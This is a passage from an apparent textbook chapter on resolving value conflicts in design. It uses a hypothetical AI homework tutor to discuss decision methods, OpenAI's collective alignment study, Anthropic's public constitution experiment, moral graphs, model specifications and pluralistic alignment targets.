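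Arrow's result depends on having nothing but rankings, as *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out in its review of such theorems. With richer information, fair procedures exist. In design, any one of three assumptions would supply it:

- **A common unit.** The company can say how many points of independent thought make up for one lost point of tradition. A weighted sum needs this.
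- **Common levels.** The company can say whether a 2 for tradition is worse than a 3 for independent thought, even if it can't say by how much.
- **A true zero on every scale.** The company can say that one tutor does twice as much for tradition as another. It could then multiply the scores without any exchange rate between the values.

Multiplying the scores gives A 5, B 10 and C 12, so C wins. If C scores 3 on tradition, its product falls to 9 and B wins. Van de Poel doubts that such a product would mean anything, and Franssen argues that nobody can measure preferences on such a scale. This leaves the common unit and the common levels as the sensible assumptions to consider, and both require judgements that no ranking contains.

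### What each method assumes

Cost-benefit analysis makes the strongest assumption, that money can measure every value. Economists often estimate these values by asking people what they would pay. But people usually offer less to keep a piece of nature than they would demand as compensation for losing it. The procession families might pay very little for an accurate description of their custom but refuse any sum to accept a mocking one, and the analyst would have to decide which answer to use.

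Some people would find the question itself offensive. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a person who names a price for betraying a friend has misunderstood friendship. Psychologists call such exchanges taboo trade-offs. One explanation is that certain values carry a moral obligation up to a minimum level. No gain elsewhere can make up for a loss below that level, but people may be quite willing to trade above it.

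Direct trade-offs don't require putting a price on values, but they still need a common unit, and the rate at which one value is traded for another may change along the scale. Most car buyers would pay more for the same improvement in safety if the car is dangerous than if it is already very safe. The 3:2 weights don't reflect this, because a rise in independent thought from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 4 to 5. It is also unclear who should choose the weights. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) calls it quite challenging to find a fair and transparent way to select and weight a community's values.

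The maximin rule picks the design whose lowest score is highest. A's lowest score is 1, B's is 2 and C's is 3, so C wins, and it still wins if its tradition score falls to 3. The rule requires score levels to be comparable across values, but it doesn't require deciding how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. It suits a company that mainly wants to avoid doing badly on any value.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. With a minimum of 3 on both values, only C passes under either reviewer's scoring. The result can still depend on arbitrary numbers. If a third reviewer gave C 2.5 for tradition, no design would pass, even though the ranking would again be unchanged. Lowering the minimum to 2 would let both B and C pass.

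So the minimum needs a basis, such as an established standard. Before the ban on CFCs, the engineers McLinden and Didion looked for a new refrigerator coolant and drew a diagram marking which substances were acceptable in toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. Of the candidates that Van de Poel compares, only HFC-134a met all three limits. The limits for toxicity and flammability came from existing industry codes, so nobody had adjusted them to favour a particular coolant. For the tutor, a score of 3 on tradition could mean passing the accuracy tests that the company had already set with the people who keep each custom.

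| Method | What it assumes | C scores (4, 3) | C scores (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Money can measure both values | Depends on the prices | Depends on the prices |
| Weighted sum, 3:2 | A common unit | C wins | A wins |
| Maximin | Common levels | C wins | C wins |
| Minimum of 3 on both | A defensible minimum for each value | Only C passes | Only C passes |
| Dropping designs that another beats on every value | Rankings only | All three remain | All three remain |

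C does well in the table, but maximin and satisficing can both lead to bad choices. Suppose engineers raise C's tradition score from 4 to 5, but its independent thought score falls from 3 to 2.9. Maximin would select the old version, and satisficing with a minimum of 3 would rule out the new one, though most people would probably choose it.

The last row of the table describes Pareto optimisation, which computer scientists often use when a system has several goals. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives an example from the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded results including total deaths and regional inequality in access. They discarded any policy that another policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Planning software for self-driving cars usually adds up weighted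 scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use instead. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios without claiming that the result is ethically right.

Pareto optimisation makes fewer assumptions, but it may leave many options, including some that nobody would seriously consider. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, since choosing the first means giving up the cake. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly criticises such methods for only postponing the weighing of values.

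No single method settles every case, so Van de Poel combines them. The company would first set minimums based on clear moral obligations and reject any design below them. Next, it would look for new designs, even if some existing ones had passed. If nothing passed, it would have to reconsider its specifications or ask whether to build the tutor at all. If several designs passed, it could trade the values off directly. The trade-offs would be less objectionable then, because every remaining design would be morally acceptable. Setting minimums first matters because weighting the values at the start could have led the company to pick A, whose pupils hardly think. The procedure has had little testing, though. Van de Poel notes that there seem to be few good examples of people designing for several values from start to finish and systematically evaluating the result.

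### Changing the requirement

Two values often conflict because of how they have been specified, and a different specification may avoid the conflict. The coolant case was resolved this way. Environmental groups objected to HFC-134a because of its effect on the climate, and Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant instead. This seemed to sacrifice safety, because the industry had specified safety as using a coolant that doesn't burn. Engineers then specified it as a low risk of the whole appliance exploding, which is what matters to a household, and coolants such as propane and isobutane could meet that requirement. The German certification institute TÜV approved the new refrigerator, and other European manufacturers followed.

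This type of conflict arises when the pupil makes a mistake about the procession and the tutor can either correct it at once or let her finish her reasoning. The company could require only that her final draft contain no such mistake. If she wrote that women have no part in the procession, the tutor would ask her how she knows, and she might find the mistake herself.

Respecifying a value can also mean giving it up while keeping its name. Van de Poel's biofuel example comes close to this. Crops grown for fuel can reduce greenhouse gas emissions but compete with food. He suggests changing the requirement from no competition with food to as little as possible. This allows fuels that compete less, but some people still pay more for food. With the tutor, a pupil who stops halfway will never see the correction. The company should therefore count how many pupils leave with the error uncorrected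 and show the figure to the people who keep the custom.

A tutor also has to apply its requirements during a conversation, when nobody from the company is present. According to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), existing approaches have not addressed how to resolve conflicts between uncertain values while a system is running. The company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how to resolve common conflicts, but pupils will always raise new ones.

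### Changing the options

Engineers can also invent a design that wasn't on the list. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the southwest, with a dam. From the late 1960s, environmentalists and fishermen objected that the dam would stop the tides and ruin the estuary's ecology. They wanted higher dikes instead, which would probably have been less safe. In June 1972, students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would close only when a flood threatened.

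The storm surge barrier reduced the conflict between safety and ecology but did not remove it. The barrier was less safe than a permanent dam and worse for the ecology than leaving the estuary open. But the country no longer had to give up the tides every day for protection it needed only occasionally. An earlier cost-benefit analysis could not have revealed this advantage, because it treated safety as priceless and left out ecology.

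Solar panels on the roof of the Dipoli building in Finland threatened to spoil its protected silhouette. This was a harder case because the panels are always there. Mok and Hyysalo (2018), in *Designing for energy transition through Value Sensitive Design*, had expected that heritage and ecological modernisation might be impossible to reconcile. They take their eventual compromise to show that solar technology doesn't always clash with heritage, but one building can't show how often designers can avoid a clash. Lars Vikström, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on small solar systems in Swedish heritage districts, says in Luleå University of Technology's *Solar panels in cultural environments require more than just new technology* (2026) that the challenge also concerns how people experience a place. Engineers can't measure that experience directly, so they have to ask the neighbours about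 it.

*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) describes a French streaming service for independent musicians. Listeners want recommendations they will like, while little-known artists want a chance to be heard. The service's recommender looks for music that is neither too close to a listener's taste nor too far from it. A fan of trip hop might get dub or acid house but not hard rock, and if she dislikes the results, the system recommends music closer to her taste. The system still has to trade usefulness against diversity, but the tradeoff is less severe than in a system that recommends only hits.

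For the tutor, the company might add a design D, which helps a pupil prepare questions for someone who keeps the custom and someone who wants to change it, and then helps her use their answers. D might score 5 for tradition and 4 for independent thought. But it takes days rather than minutes, and the people she interviews may not want their words in a company's database. New options often bring new values into the choice. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) offers designers a map on which they can arrange and rearrange such tensions. The paper criticises numeric evaluations for cutting this kind of thinking short. A team that scored A, B and C too early might never have thought of D.

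### When neither option is better

Suppose two tutors meet every minimum requirement. One gives richer accounts of customs and the other asks better questions, and nobody can say which is better overall. Philosophers use the small improvement argument to show that such options need not be equal. If the tutors were exactly equal, any small improvement to the first, such as a clearer map of the procession's route, would make it better than the second. Someone who still can't choose after the map has improved has to accept that the tutors were not equal before. Raz's version compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist.

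The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, revised 2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Values that have no common scale can produce such options, but don't always. A tutor that is very slightly worse on tradition and far better on independent thought may be clearly better overall, even if nobody can say how much of one value is worth a given amount of the other.

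Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small step along the series can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics have challenged this step-by-step reasoning.

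In 2022 the philosopher Kozlovski brought Chang's idea into value-sensitive design. Kozlovski's example is a choice between two nuclear reactors, one much more secure and the other much more sustainable. The values hierarchy doesn't settle the choice, because designers could defend several specifications and may have no grounds for preferring one. A pluralist ethical theory doesn't help either, since its basic values can conflict. Kozlovski argues that if the reactors are on a par, the decision-makers have sufficient reason to choose either, and the rational course is to commit to one. A society that commits to a green identity creates a new reason to build the more sustainable reactor. Such a commitment counts only when the ordinary reasons don't decide the choice, so it can't justify an unacceptably insecure reactor.

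This advice doesn't settle which of the two tutors a company should choose. A company that commits itself to pupils who think for themselves gets a reason to choose the questioning tutor, and one that commits itself to local heritage gets a reason to choose the other. Parity permits either commitment without recommending one. The economist Amartya Sen's account of maximisation already allows a person to choose any option that isn't worse than another, without adding parity as a fourth relation.

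The company also has to know that the tutors really are on a par, because ignorance produces the same hesitation but calls for a different response, such as a trial in a few classes. Wang suggests a test that could help, in which a system applies every set of weights that seems permissible and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. With the original three designs, if the company thinks tradition should have between 55% and 65% of the weight, C always scores highest and the choice is easy. If anything from 40% to 70% seems defensible, each design scores highest under some of the weights. Raising A's score for independent thought from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change that, as one would expect from the small improvement argument. Wang offers this test as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is technically feasible. The company would also still have to decide which weights are permissible, though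 a range is easier to defend than a single number.

Survey answers are a poor guide here. As Wang points out, a person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking about it. A parent's choice between two sample replies is ambiguous in the same way. The company could add an "either would do" option, but Wang doubts that most people can tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty.

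Commitment is most useful after the choice. Without it, the company could replace the heritage tutor with the questioning one, and a year later replace that with a slightly worse version of the heritage tutor. If the options are on a par at each step, each switch seems permissible, yet the company ends up with a worse product than it started with, and teachers have had to learn three products. Chang's commitments would prevent this, as would Broome's suggestion that choosing the questioning tutor over the original heritage tutor already means rejecting any worse version of it. Under either view, the company should record what it chose and why, and should not present the choice as the result of a calculation.

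It remains unclear whose commitment counts. Kozlovski proposes that the people a design affects should make it, but accepts that this part of the theory needs more work. In Kozlovski's example of a newsfeed that could show users either a range of opinions or mostly their own, the decision might belong to the company, each user or the public, depending on how far the effects reach. For a school tutor, this part of the theory matters most, since pupils, parents and the village could each claim to be the ones affected.

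### When people disagree

Designers need other methods when people disagree with each other, though a new design sometimes resolves this too. In 2007 Miller, Friedman and colleagues developed a survey method for finding features that different groups can accept. A "value dam" is a feature that some people, even just a few, strongly oppose. A "value flow" is a feature that many people want because of their values. Designers try to avoid the dams and include the flows. The team used the method on software for sharing code. Users objected to records of who searched for what, but liked knowing how often others used their contributions. The system therefore logged how often people used each piece of code, but not who had searched for it.

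Value dams protect small groups whose objections an average would hide, such as the procession families. If those families strongly object to invented details about a sacred rite, the tutor must not invent any, even if there are only a few families. But the same rule would let a handful of people block all help with critical essays. Kozlovski objects that the method can confuse what people prefer with what the company ought to do. The company can apply the limit it already set for its reviewers and count objections to how the tutor describes a custom, but not objections to what pupils argue.

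People can also negotiate. One group might accept critical essays in return for a yearly review of the tutor's descriptions. But Van de Poel warns that a compromise may satisfy the most powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable, because marginalised groups and future generations had little or no say. Unlike the procession families, an education authority that buys 10,000 licences can threaten to leave. If the authority dislikes controversy, it may bargain with the company alone, and pupils may lose help with any essay that could annoy someone. Setting minimums before the bargaining starts gives some protection, as long as the authority doesn't set them.

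Adding up everyone's views doesn't avoid the problem. When people rank three or more designs and the company has only their rankings, Arrow's theorem applies in its original form. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes adding up views from finding principles that everyone already shares and from reaching principles through voting and discussion.

Deliberation asks people to give reasons and perhaps change their minds. They may reach what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on some matters without sharing the values or moral theories behind them. In design, they might accept the same requirement for different reasons. A grandmother and a reformer may both want the tutor to ask pupils for their own reasons. The grandmother expects children who look into the procession to grow fond of it, while the reformer expects them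 to see that the rule is unfair. The company can build the feature without deciding which of them is right.

Agreement like this may not extend to the next case. Two parents who support helping with an essay against the men-only rule may disagree about helping with one that defends it. The company should therefore show people how a requirement applies to both essays, and to a custom of their own, before asking them to agree on it.

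## Using public input to write rules for AI models

The homework company buys its language model from a larger developer, so the writing tutor's behaviour also depends on the rules in that developer's model specification. Anthropic let members of the public help write such rules in 2023, as did OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how researchers used people's opinions of particular answers to make changes to the published Model Spec.

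OpenAI had already tested public input in pilot studies. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, reports that around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and some proposed rules. The results influenced a few changes, though OpenAI didn't say which, and it warned that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### Ranking answers instead of reading rules

For the main study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the other countries averaged about 37 participants each. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

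Participants did not read the Model Spec itself but read prompts that the researchers had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with one answer from GPT-4o and three that the team had generated to cover different realistic opinions. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote some criteria of their own. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, so the study collected between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings.

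This design avoids much of the vagueness of an opinion poll. Someone who thinks AI should respect tradition would have to decide whether that means adding a paragraph about the procession to the pupil's essay. But the researchers' choice of prompts and answers limits what people can express. If none of the four answers suggests that the pupil talk to her grandfather, a participant who thinks the assistant should suggest it can only say so in their reasons or criteria.

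### Comparing people with the specification

To find out where the Model Spec departed from people's views, OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem before answering. This "Model Spec Ranker" ranked the same four answers according to the Spec. In the homework example, the two rankings might look like this:

| Reply to the pupil | Participant | Ranker |
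|---|---|---|
| Draft the essay and add what the procession means to those who keep it | 1 | 2 |
| Draft the essay as asked | 2 | 1 |
| Ask what seems unfair before drafting anything | 3 | 3 |
| Suggest another topic | 4 | 4 |

Four answers make six pairs. The participant and the ranker put five of the six pairs in the same order, so they agree on 83%.

OpenAI reports average agreement of about 80% with GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker. If this figure counts pairs of answers, as a reference to "pairwise preferences" in the study's limitations suggests, guessing would have given 50%. Agreement of 80% is much better, but the ranker's top answer could still differ from the public's, and a user normally sees only the top answer. In the table, the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two answers. If that happened on every prompt, agreement would still be 83%.

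High agreement could also come from the model that ranked the answers rather than from the Spec. OpenAI had already trained this model on data related to human preferences, and it acknowledges that this probably affects how the model interprets the Spec. A control could test this by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Spec would account for little of it.

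The Spec's wording also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. One ranker might take this as a reason to draft the pupil's essay without comment, and another as a reason to mention the other side.

The team also measured agreement for separate sections of the Spec, using only conversations that GPT-5 Thinking had given the top grade for relevance to that section. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An essay attacking a religious custom is more like these topics than the first group, so the overall figure of 80% probably overstates agreement about such essays.

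### Turning a gap into a proposed rule

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. Suppose people want the model to help with the pupil's essay, and the Spec supports such help but leaves some doubt about whether it covers religious customs. OpenAI could clarify the rule by adding a sentence. If people instead wanted the model to refuse to help with any criticism of sacred customs, OpenAI would have to give up one of its principles. It says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its order of authority.

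The researchers developed proposals in two ways, both focused on the largest gaps. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the rankings and reasons, then drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker ranked the answers again under each draft, and the system selected the drafts that brought these rankings closer to the participants' rankings. The team tried giving the drafting model large batches of conversations, which can reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which let it consider subtler points. The two methods produced many of the same proposals.

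In the other version, a researcher read people's preferences and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, this approach showed that people would want the model to infer suicidal intent that a user expressed indirectly, which the automated version missed. However, this approach is hard to scale, because no researcher could read the reasons of a million people.

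Another weakness of the automated version is that it rewards any wording that makes one particular ranker agree with one set of rankings. Suppose most participants prefer the reply that asks the pupil questions before drafting. A rule such as "ask before you write" would raise agreement on that prompt, but it would also delay someone who needs a funeral speech within the hour. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by testing each draft of the rules on prompts that weren't used to write it. A researcher is more likely to notice a problem like the funeral speech, but she may also read her own opinions into other people's reasons.

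### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing people's preferences against planned product changes, safety policy and risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale manipulation. The researchers revised the proposals by hand during this process.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule keeps that condition, but describes the permitted content as written for "an unspecified or broad audience". It adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician, party or campaign.

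This clarification would help the pupil if the procession had become a political issue in her village. A model that follows the rule can make her class essay persuasive because the essay has a broad audience, but it cannot write a letter designed to exploit one councillor's fear of losing his seat.

OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that many participants supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, this fitted what OpenAI already intended, but the company postponed it pending more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that participants in a brief ranking exercise may not fully consider such safety questions. For example,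 ranking one tailored political message doesn't show a participant what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them. Still, OpenAI employees alone decided that this risk outweighed the public's preference.

The changes appeared soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credits the collective alignment process with several improvements in the version of 12 September 2025. The notes on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 do not mention public input or a second round of the study. Neither does the note of 29 October 2026, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces.

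In March 2026, OpenAI still said it was investing in collective alignment. It also said that many changes since 2024 had come from public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism. Anyone can comment this way, but those who do are self-selected and likely to know more about AI than the average member of the public.

### What nobody asked the participants

The team never showed participants the final wording of the rules. OpenAI admits it may have misread their intentions, and that the only way to be sure is to ask people about the proposed change and its effects on the model. In the homework example, participants who gave the top rank to the essay with the extra paragraph may have found the procession interesting, but they might object to a rule that adds a paragraph in defence of tradition to every critical essay.

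Participants didn't have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. Similarly, people who prefer a tutor that asks questions would not learn from the exercise how many pupils give up before it starts to help.

The study also looked for preferences shared across the crowd, so a small group with a strong objection, such as the procession families, would have had little influence on the result. Grandparents who don't read English could not have taken part at all. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. It also worries that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find it hard to understand.

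The homework company could avoid some of these problems with little effort, since it needs only a few rules of its own. After drafting a rule, it could have the tutor answer twenty new requests with and without the rule. The participants in the original ranking would then read the rule, compare the replies and say whether this was what they had meant. The company could also tell them about the rule's drawbacks, for example that pupils take four minutes longer to get a first draft. If half the participants rejected the wording, the company would know, before any pupil was affected, that it had misunderstood them.

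### An earlier design: voting on principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write principles for an AI model. In 2023, about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

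Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and it found two groups in this case. To score a statement, it multiplies the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements that have few votes. A statement therefore needs support in both groups to get a high score. The homework company's two values, and a more specific statement, might do as follows (the votes are invented):

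| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should respect people's traditions | 85% | 95% | 0.81 |
| AI should encourage people to think for themselves | 95% | 88% | 0.84 |
| AI should help a pupil argue against a local custom | 90% | 40% | 0.36 |

If the first group is twice as large as the second, 73% of all voters support the third statement, yet it gets by far the lowest score. This scoring method protects the smaller group from being outvoted. It also favours vague statements, because both groups can accept the first two without agreeing on what the assistant should do for the pupil.

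The team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, in the form "Choose the response that...". The resulting public constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

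In this kind of training, a model normally compares two answers using one principle drawn at random, and its choices become training data. With the two values above, the model might choose the answer that explains the procession when it applies the principle about tradition, and the answer that questions the pupil when it applies the one about independent thought. The principles are not ranked, so the balance between them would depend on details of the training that nobody voted on.

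The experiment had one documented effect on a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to the model's constitution, and that the principle came from this research.

### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman argued that broad principles leave too much open to interpretation. With OpenAI funding, they developed a different method, the moral graph. A participant talks to a chatbot about how an AI model should answer a difficult question. The chatbot asks what the participant would pay attention to in making a good choice, and summarises the answer on a card.

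For the pupil's essay, one person might begin with "respect tradition". After some questions, her card might mention what people feel as they walk behind the statue, and the moment when a child understands why her grandfather cares about it. Another person might begin with "encourage independent thought" and end up with a card that mentions which reasons the pupil found by herself and whether she could defend them to a friend. A model could look for these things in a conversation more easily than it could apply the original statements, which give it little to look for.

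Participants then read stories about a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another in the same situation, and say whether that person has become wiser. If enough say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. One story might be about a teacher who used to protect the procession from criticism and now wants pupils to know it well enough to judge it. If most participants thought she had become wiser, the model would follow her second value when helping with school essays. For a mourner asking how to behave at a funeral rite, the arrow might well point the other way.

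The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked high, although nobody had labelled these people experts. This is promising for the procession families, who would easily lose an ordinary vote.

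However, a language model wrote the cards and the stories, and a value may sound wiser just because it comes at the end of a story. Researchers could check this by reversing some of the stories. Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that an AI model would give better answers, and the study did not train a model on the graph. In 2025, the three researchers and a larger group argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* that institutions as well as AI systems need richer descriptions of people's values than preferences or slogans.

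The moral graph method involves asking people directly to compare values in context, which OpenAI's study did not do. An advantage of OpenAI's method is that participants judge actual answers, so a developer can see what a preference would change.

### What the specifications say about independent thought

The Model Spec that OpenAI published in October 2026 gives more attention to users' own reasoning than to tradition. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

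Human agency is the value closest to independent thought. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had written about maximising users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool. An assistant can respect that kind of autonomy by doing whatever a pupil asks, including writing her whole essay, but it has to do more to strengthen her ability to understand. The idea was not entirely new, since OpenAI had said in February 2025 that its models should help users make their own best decisions. But Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, lists principles on supporting users' understanding and decisions among the additions of October 2026.

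*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The model could therefore tell the pupil that some women in the village defend the men-only rule, but it should not quietly soften her essay because it predicts she will regret it later.

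Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views and to foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could influence a whole society. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills.

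A pupil who asks for an essay could be in either position. The company can tell the writing tutor's model that schools want pupils to learn, but the model in the general homework assistant would have to guess or ask.

### What they say about tradition

None of OpenAI's five values is about tradition. The closest is a new default on following relevant social norms, which Newsroom America connects with care. A social norm here is a standard of behaviour for a particular setting, such as speaking gently to someone who is grieving. A model can follow such norms without taking a position on whether people should keep their customs.

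The pupil's village may have a norm that children don't criticise the procession. Whether the model should follow it depends on what counts as "relevant". OpenAI's earlier statements suggest that the model should help her anyway. In February 2025, it encouraged answering culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. It also said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm.

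Worked examples could settle such questions, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't help with difficult cases. The pupil's essay would be a better example, since the model can't both follow the village's norm and help her say what she thinks.

Anthropic's constitution includes traditions in a long list of things Claude should weigh when deciding how to help. Under its guidance on pluralism, Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity and should honour existing institutions and forms of life, which is closer to the value that surveys measure. But the same list includes fairness, education and people's autonomy, and Claude has to judge how to balance them in each case. The constitution could support both a respectful description of the procession families' custom and the pupil's essay.

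### Whether any of this came from the public

There is little evidence that these passages on tradition and independent thought came from public input. The release note reproduced by Releasebot describes the October 2026 changes as clearer guidance for unfamiliar situations. OpenAI says any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Anthropic said it sought feedback on its constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It has replaced its old list of principles with a long explanatory document, so the disability principle from the 2023 experiment is no longer a separate rule.

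The companies may still have been influenced by the public in ways they didn't record. Employees read surveys, complaints and newspaper articles, all of which could have influenced a passage on users' own reasoning. Without a record, outsiders can't check whether a company understood people correctly or merely found support for what it already wanted to do. The rule on political persuasion is easier to check, because OpenAI published the participants' rankings and reasons along with the change. A critic can use that data to argue that the participants meant something else.

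## Training and testing models against chosen values

Once the homework company has written its rules, it has to make a language model follow them. It can instruct the model or retrain it, but either may also change behaviour the company wanted to keep. The company then needs to test how the model treats pupils, which a questionnaire about values may not measure.

### Instructions, examples and preferences

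The easiest method is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "describe customs accurately, and ask the pupil for her reasons before offering any". The company can also add a few sample conversations to the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so the company can change the instruction in a minute or write a different one for each school.

In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects requests with good replies and adjusts the model's parameters to make similar replies more likely. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model to predict which reply people prefer, then train the main model to produce replies that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and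 makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs can teach a contrast that single examples can't. For example, two replies may both be polite and accurate, while only one leaves the judgement to the pupil.

### Four kinds of target

Suppose a boy writes to the assistant: "My grandfather wants me to carry the saint's statue this year, as he did. I'd rather not. Should I?" The usual training methods give a model one default behaviour for him and every other user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three alternatives.

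| Target | What the model does | Answer to the boy |
|---|---|---|
| One default | Treats every user the same way | Everyone who asks hears, for example, that the choice is theirs but they should talk to their grandfather first |
| A range of reasonable answers ("Overton pluralism") | Covers all the reasonable answers in its reply | Reasons to carry the statue, reasons to decline, and options in between, such as walking beside it |
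| Adjustable behaviour ("steerable pluralism") | Faithfully reflects a perspective that somebody has chosen | Advice based on duty to the village, or on his own wishes, depending on the setting |
| Answers in proportion to a population ("distributional pluralism") | Gives each answer as often as that population would | If 70% of villagers would say yes, the model says yes in about 70 of 100 conversations |

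The first alternative takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may also exclude unsafe answers. A model that covers the range of reasonable answers helps the boy decide for himself, which suits independent thought. But it can create a false balance if it presents a view that almost nobody holds as equal to a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they cite other researchers' work indicating that models at the time were poor at this.

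An adjustable model can serve a user who wants advice from within his tradition. But someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "Catholic villager" can lead to stereotypes. It also matters who controls the setting, because if the grandfather sets up the boy's account, the model may repeat opinions the boy has already heard from him.

Proportional answers are useful to researchers who want to test a survey on a simulated population before paying real respondents. They make little sense as advice to one person, because the boy's answer would depend on chance. They also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and the developer has to choose whether to copy the opinions of the village, the country or the world.

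Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may not be able to meet all these definitions at once. The writing tutor must give arguments for at least two positions, which is a small version of the range of reasonable answers. A teacher could then use a setting to adjust how many questions the tutor asks without changing that requirement.

### What developers have done with these targets

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have adjusted models to fit particular cultures and individual users. To check whether a model's answers match the proportions of views in a population, researchers commonly use two collections of survey questions, one American and one international. Models need less adaptation to present a range of reasonable answers, because long chatbot replies often mention several views already.

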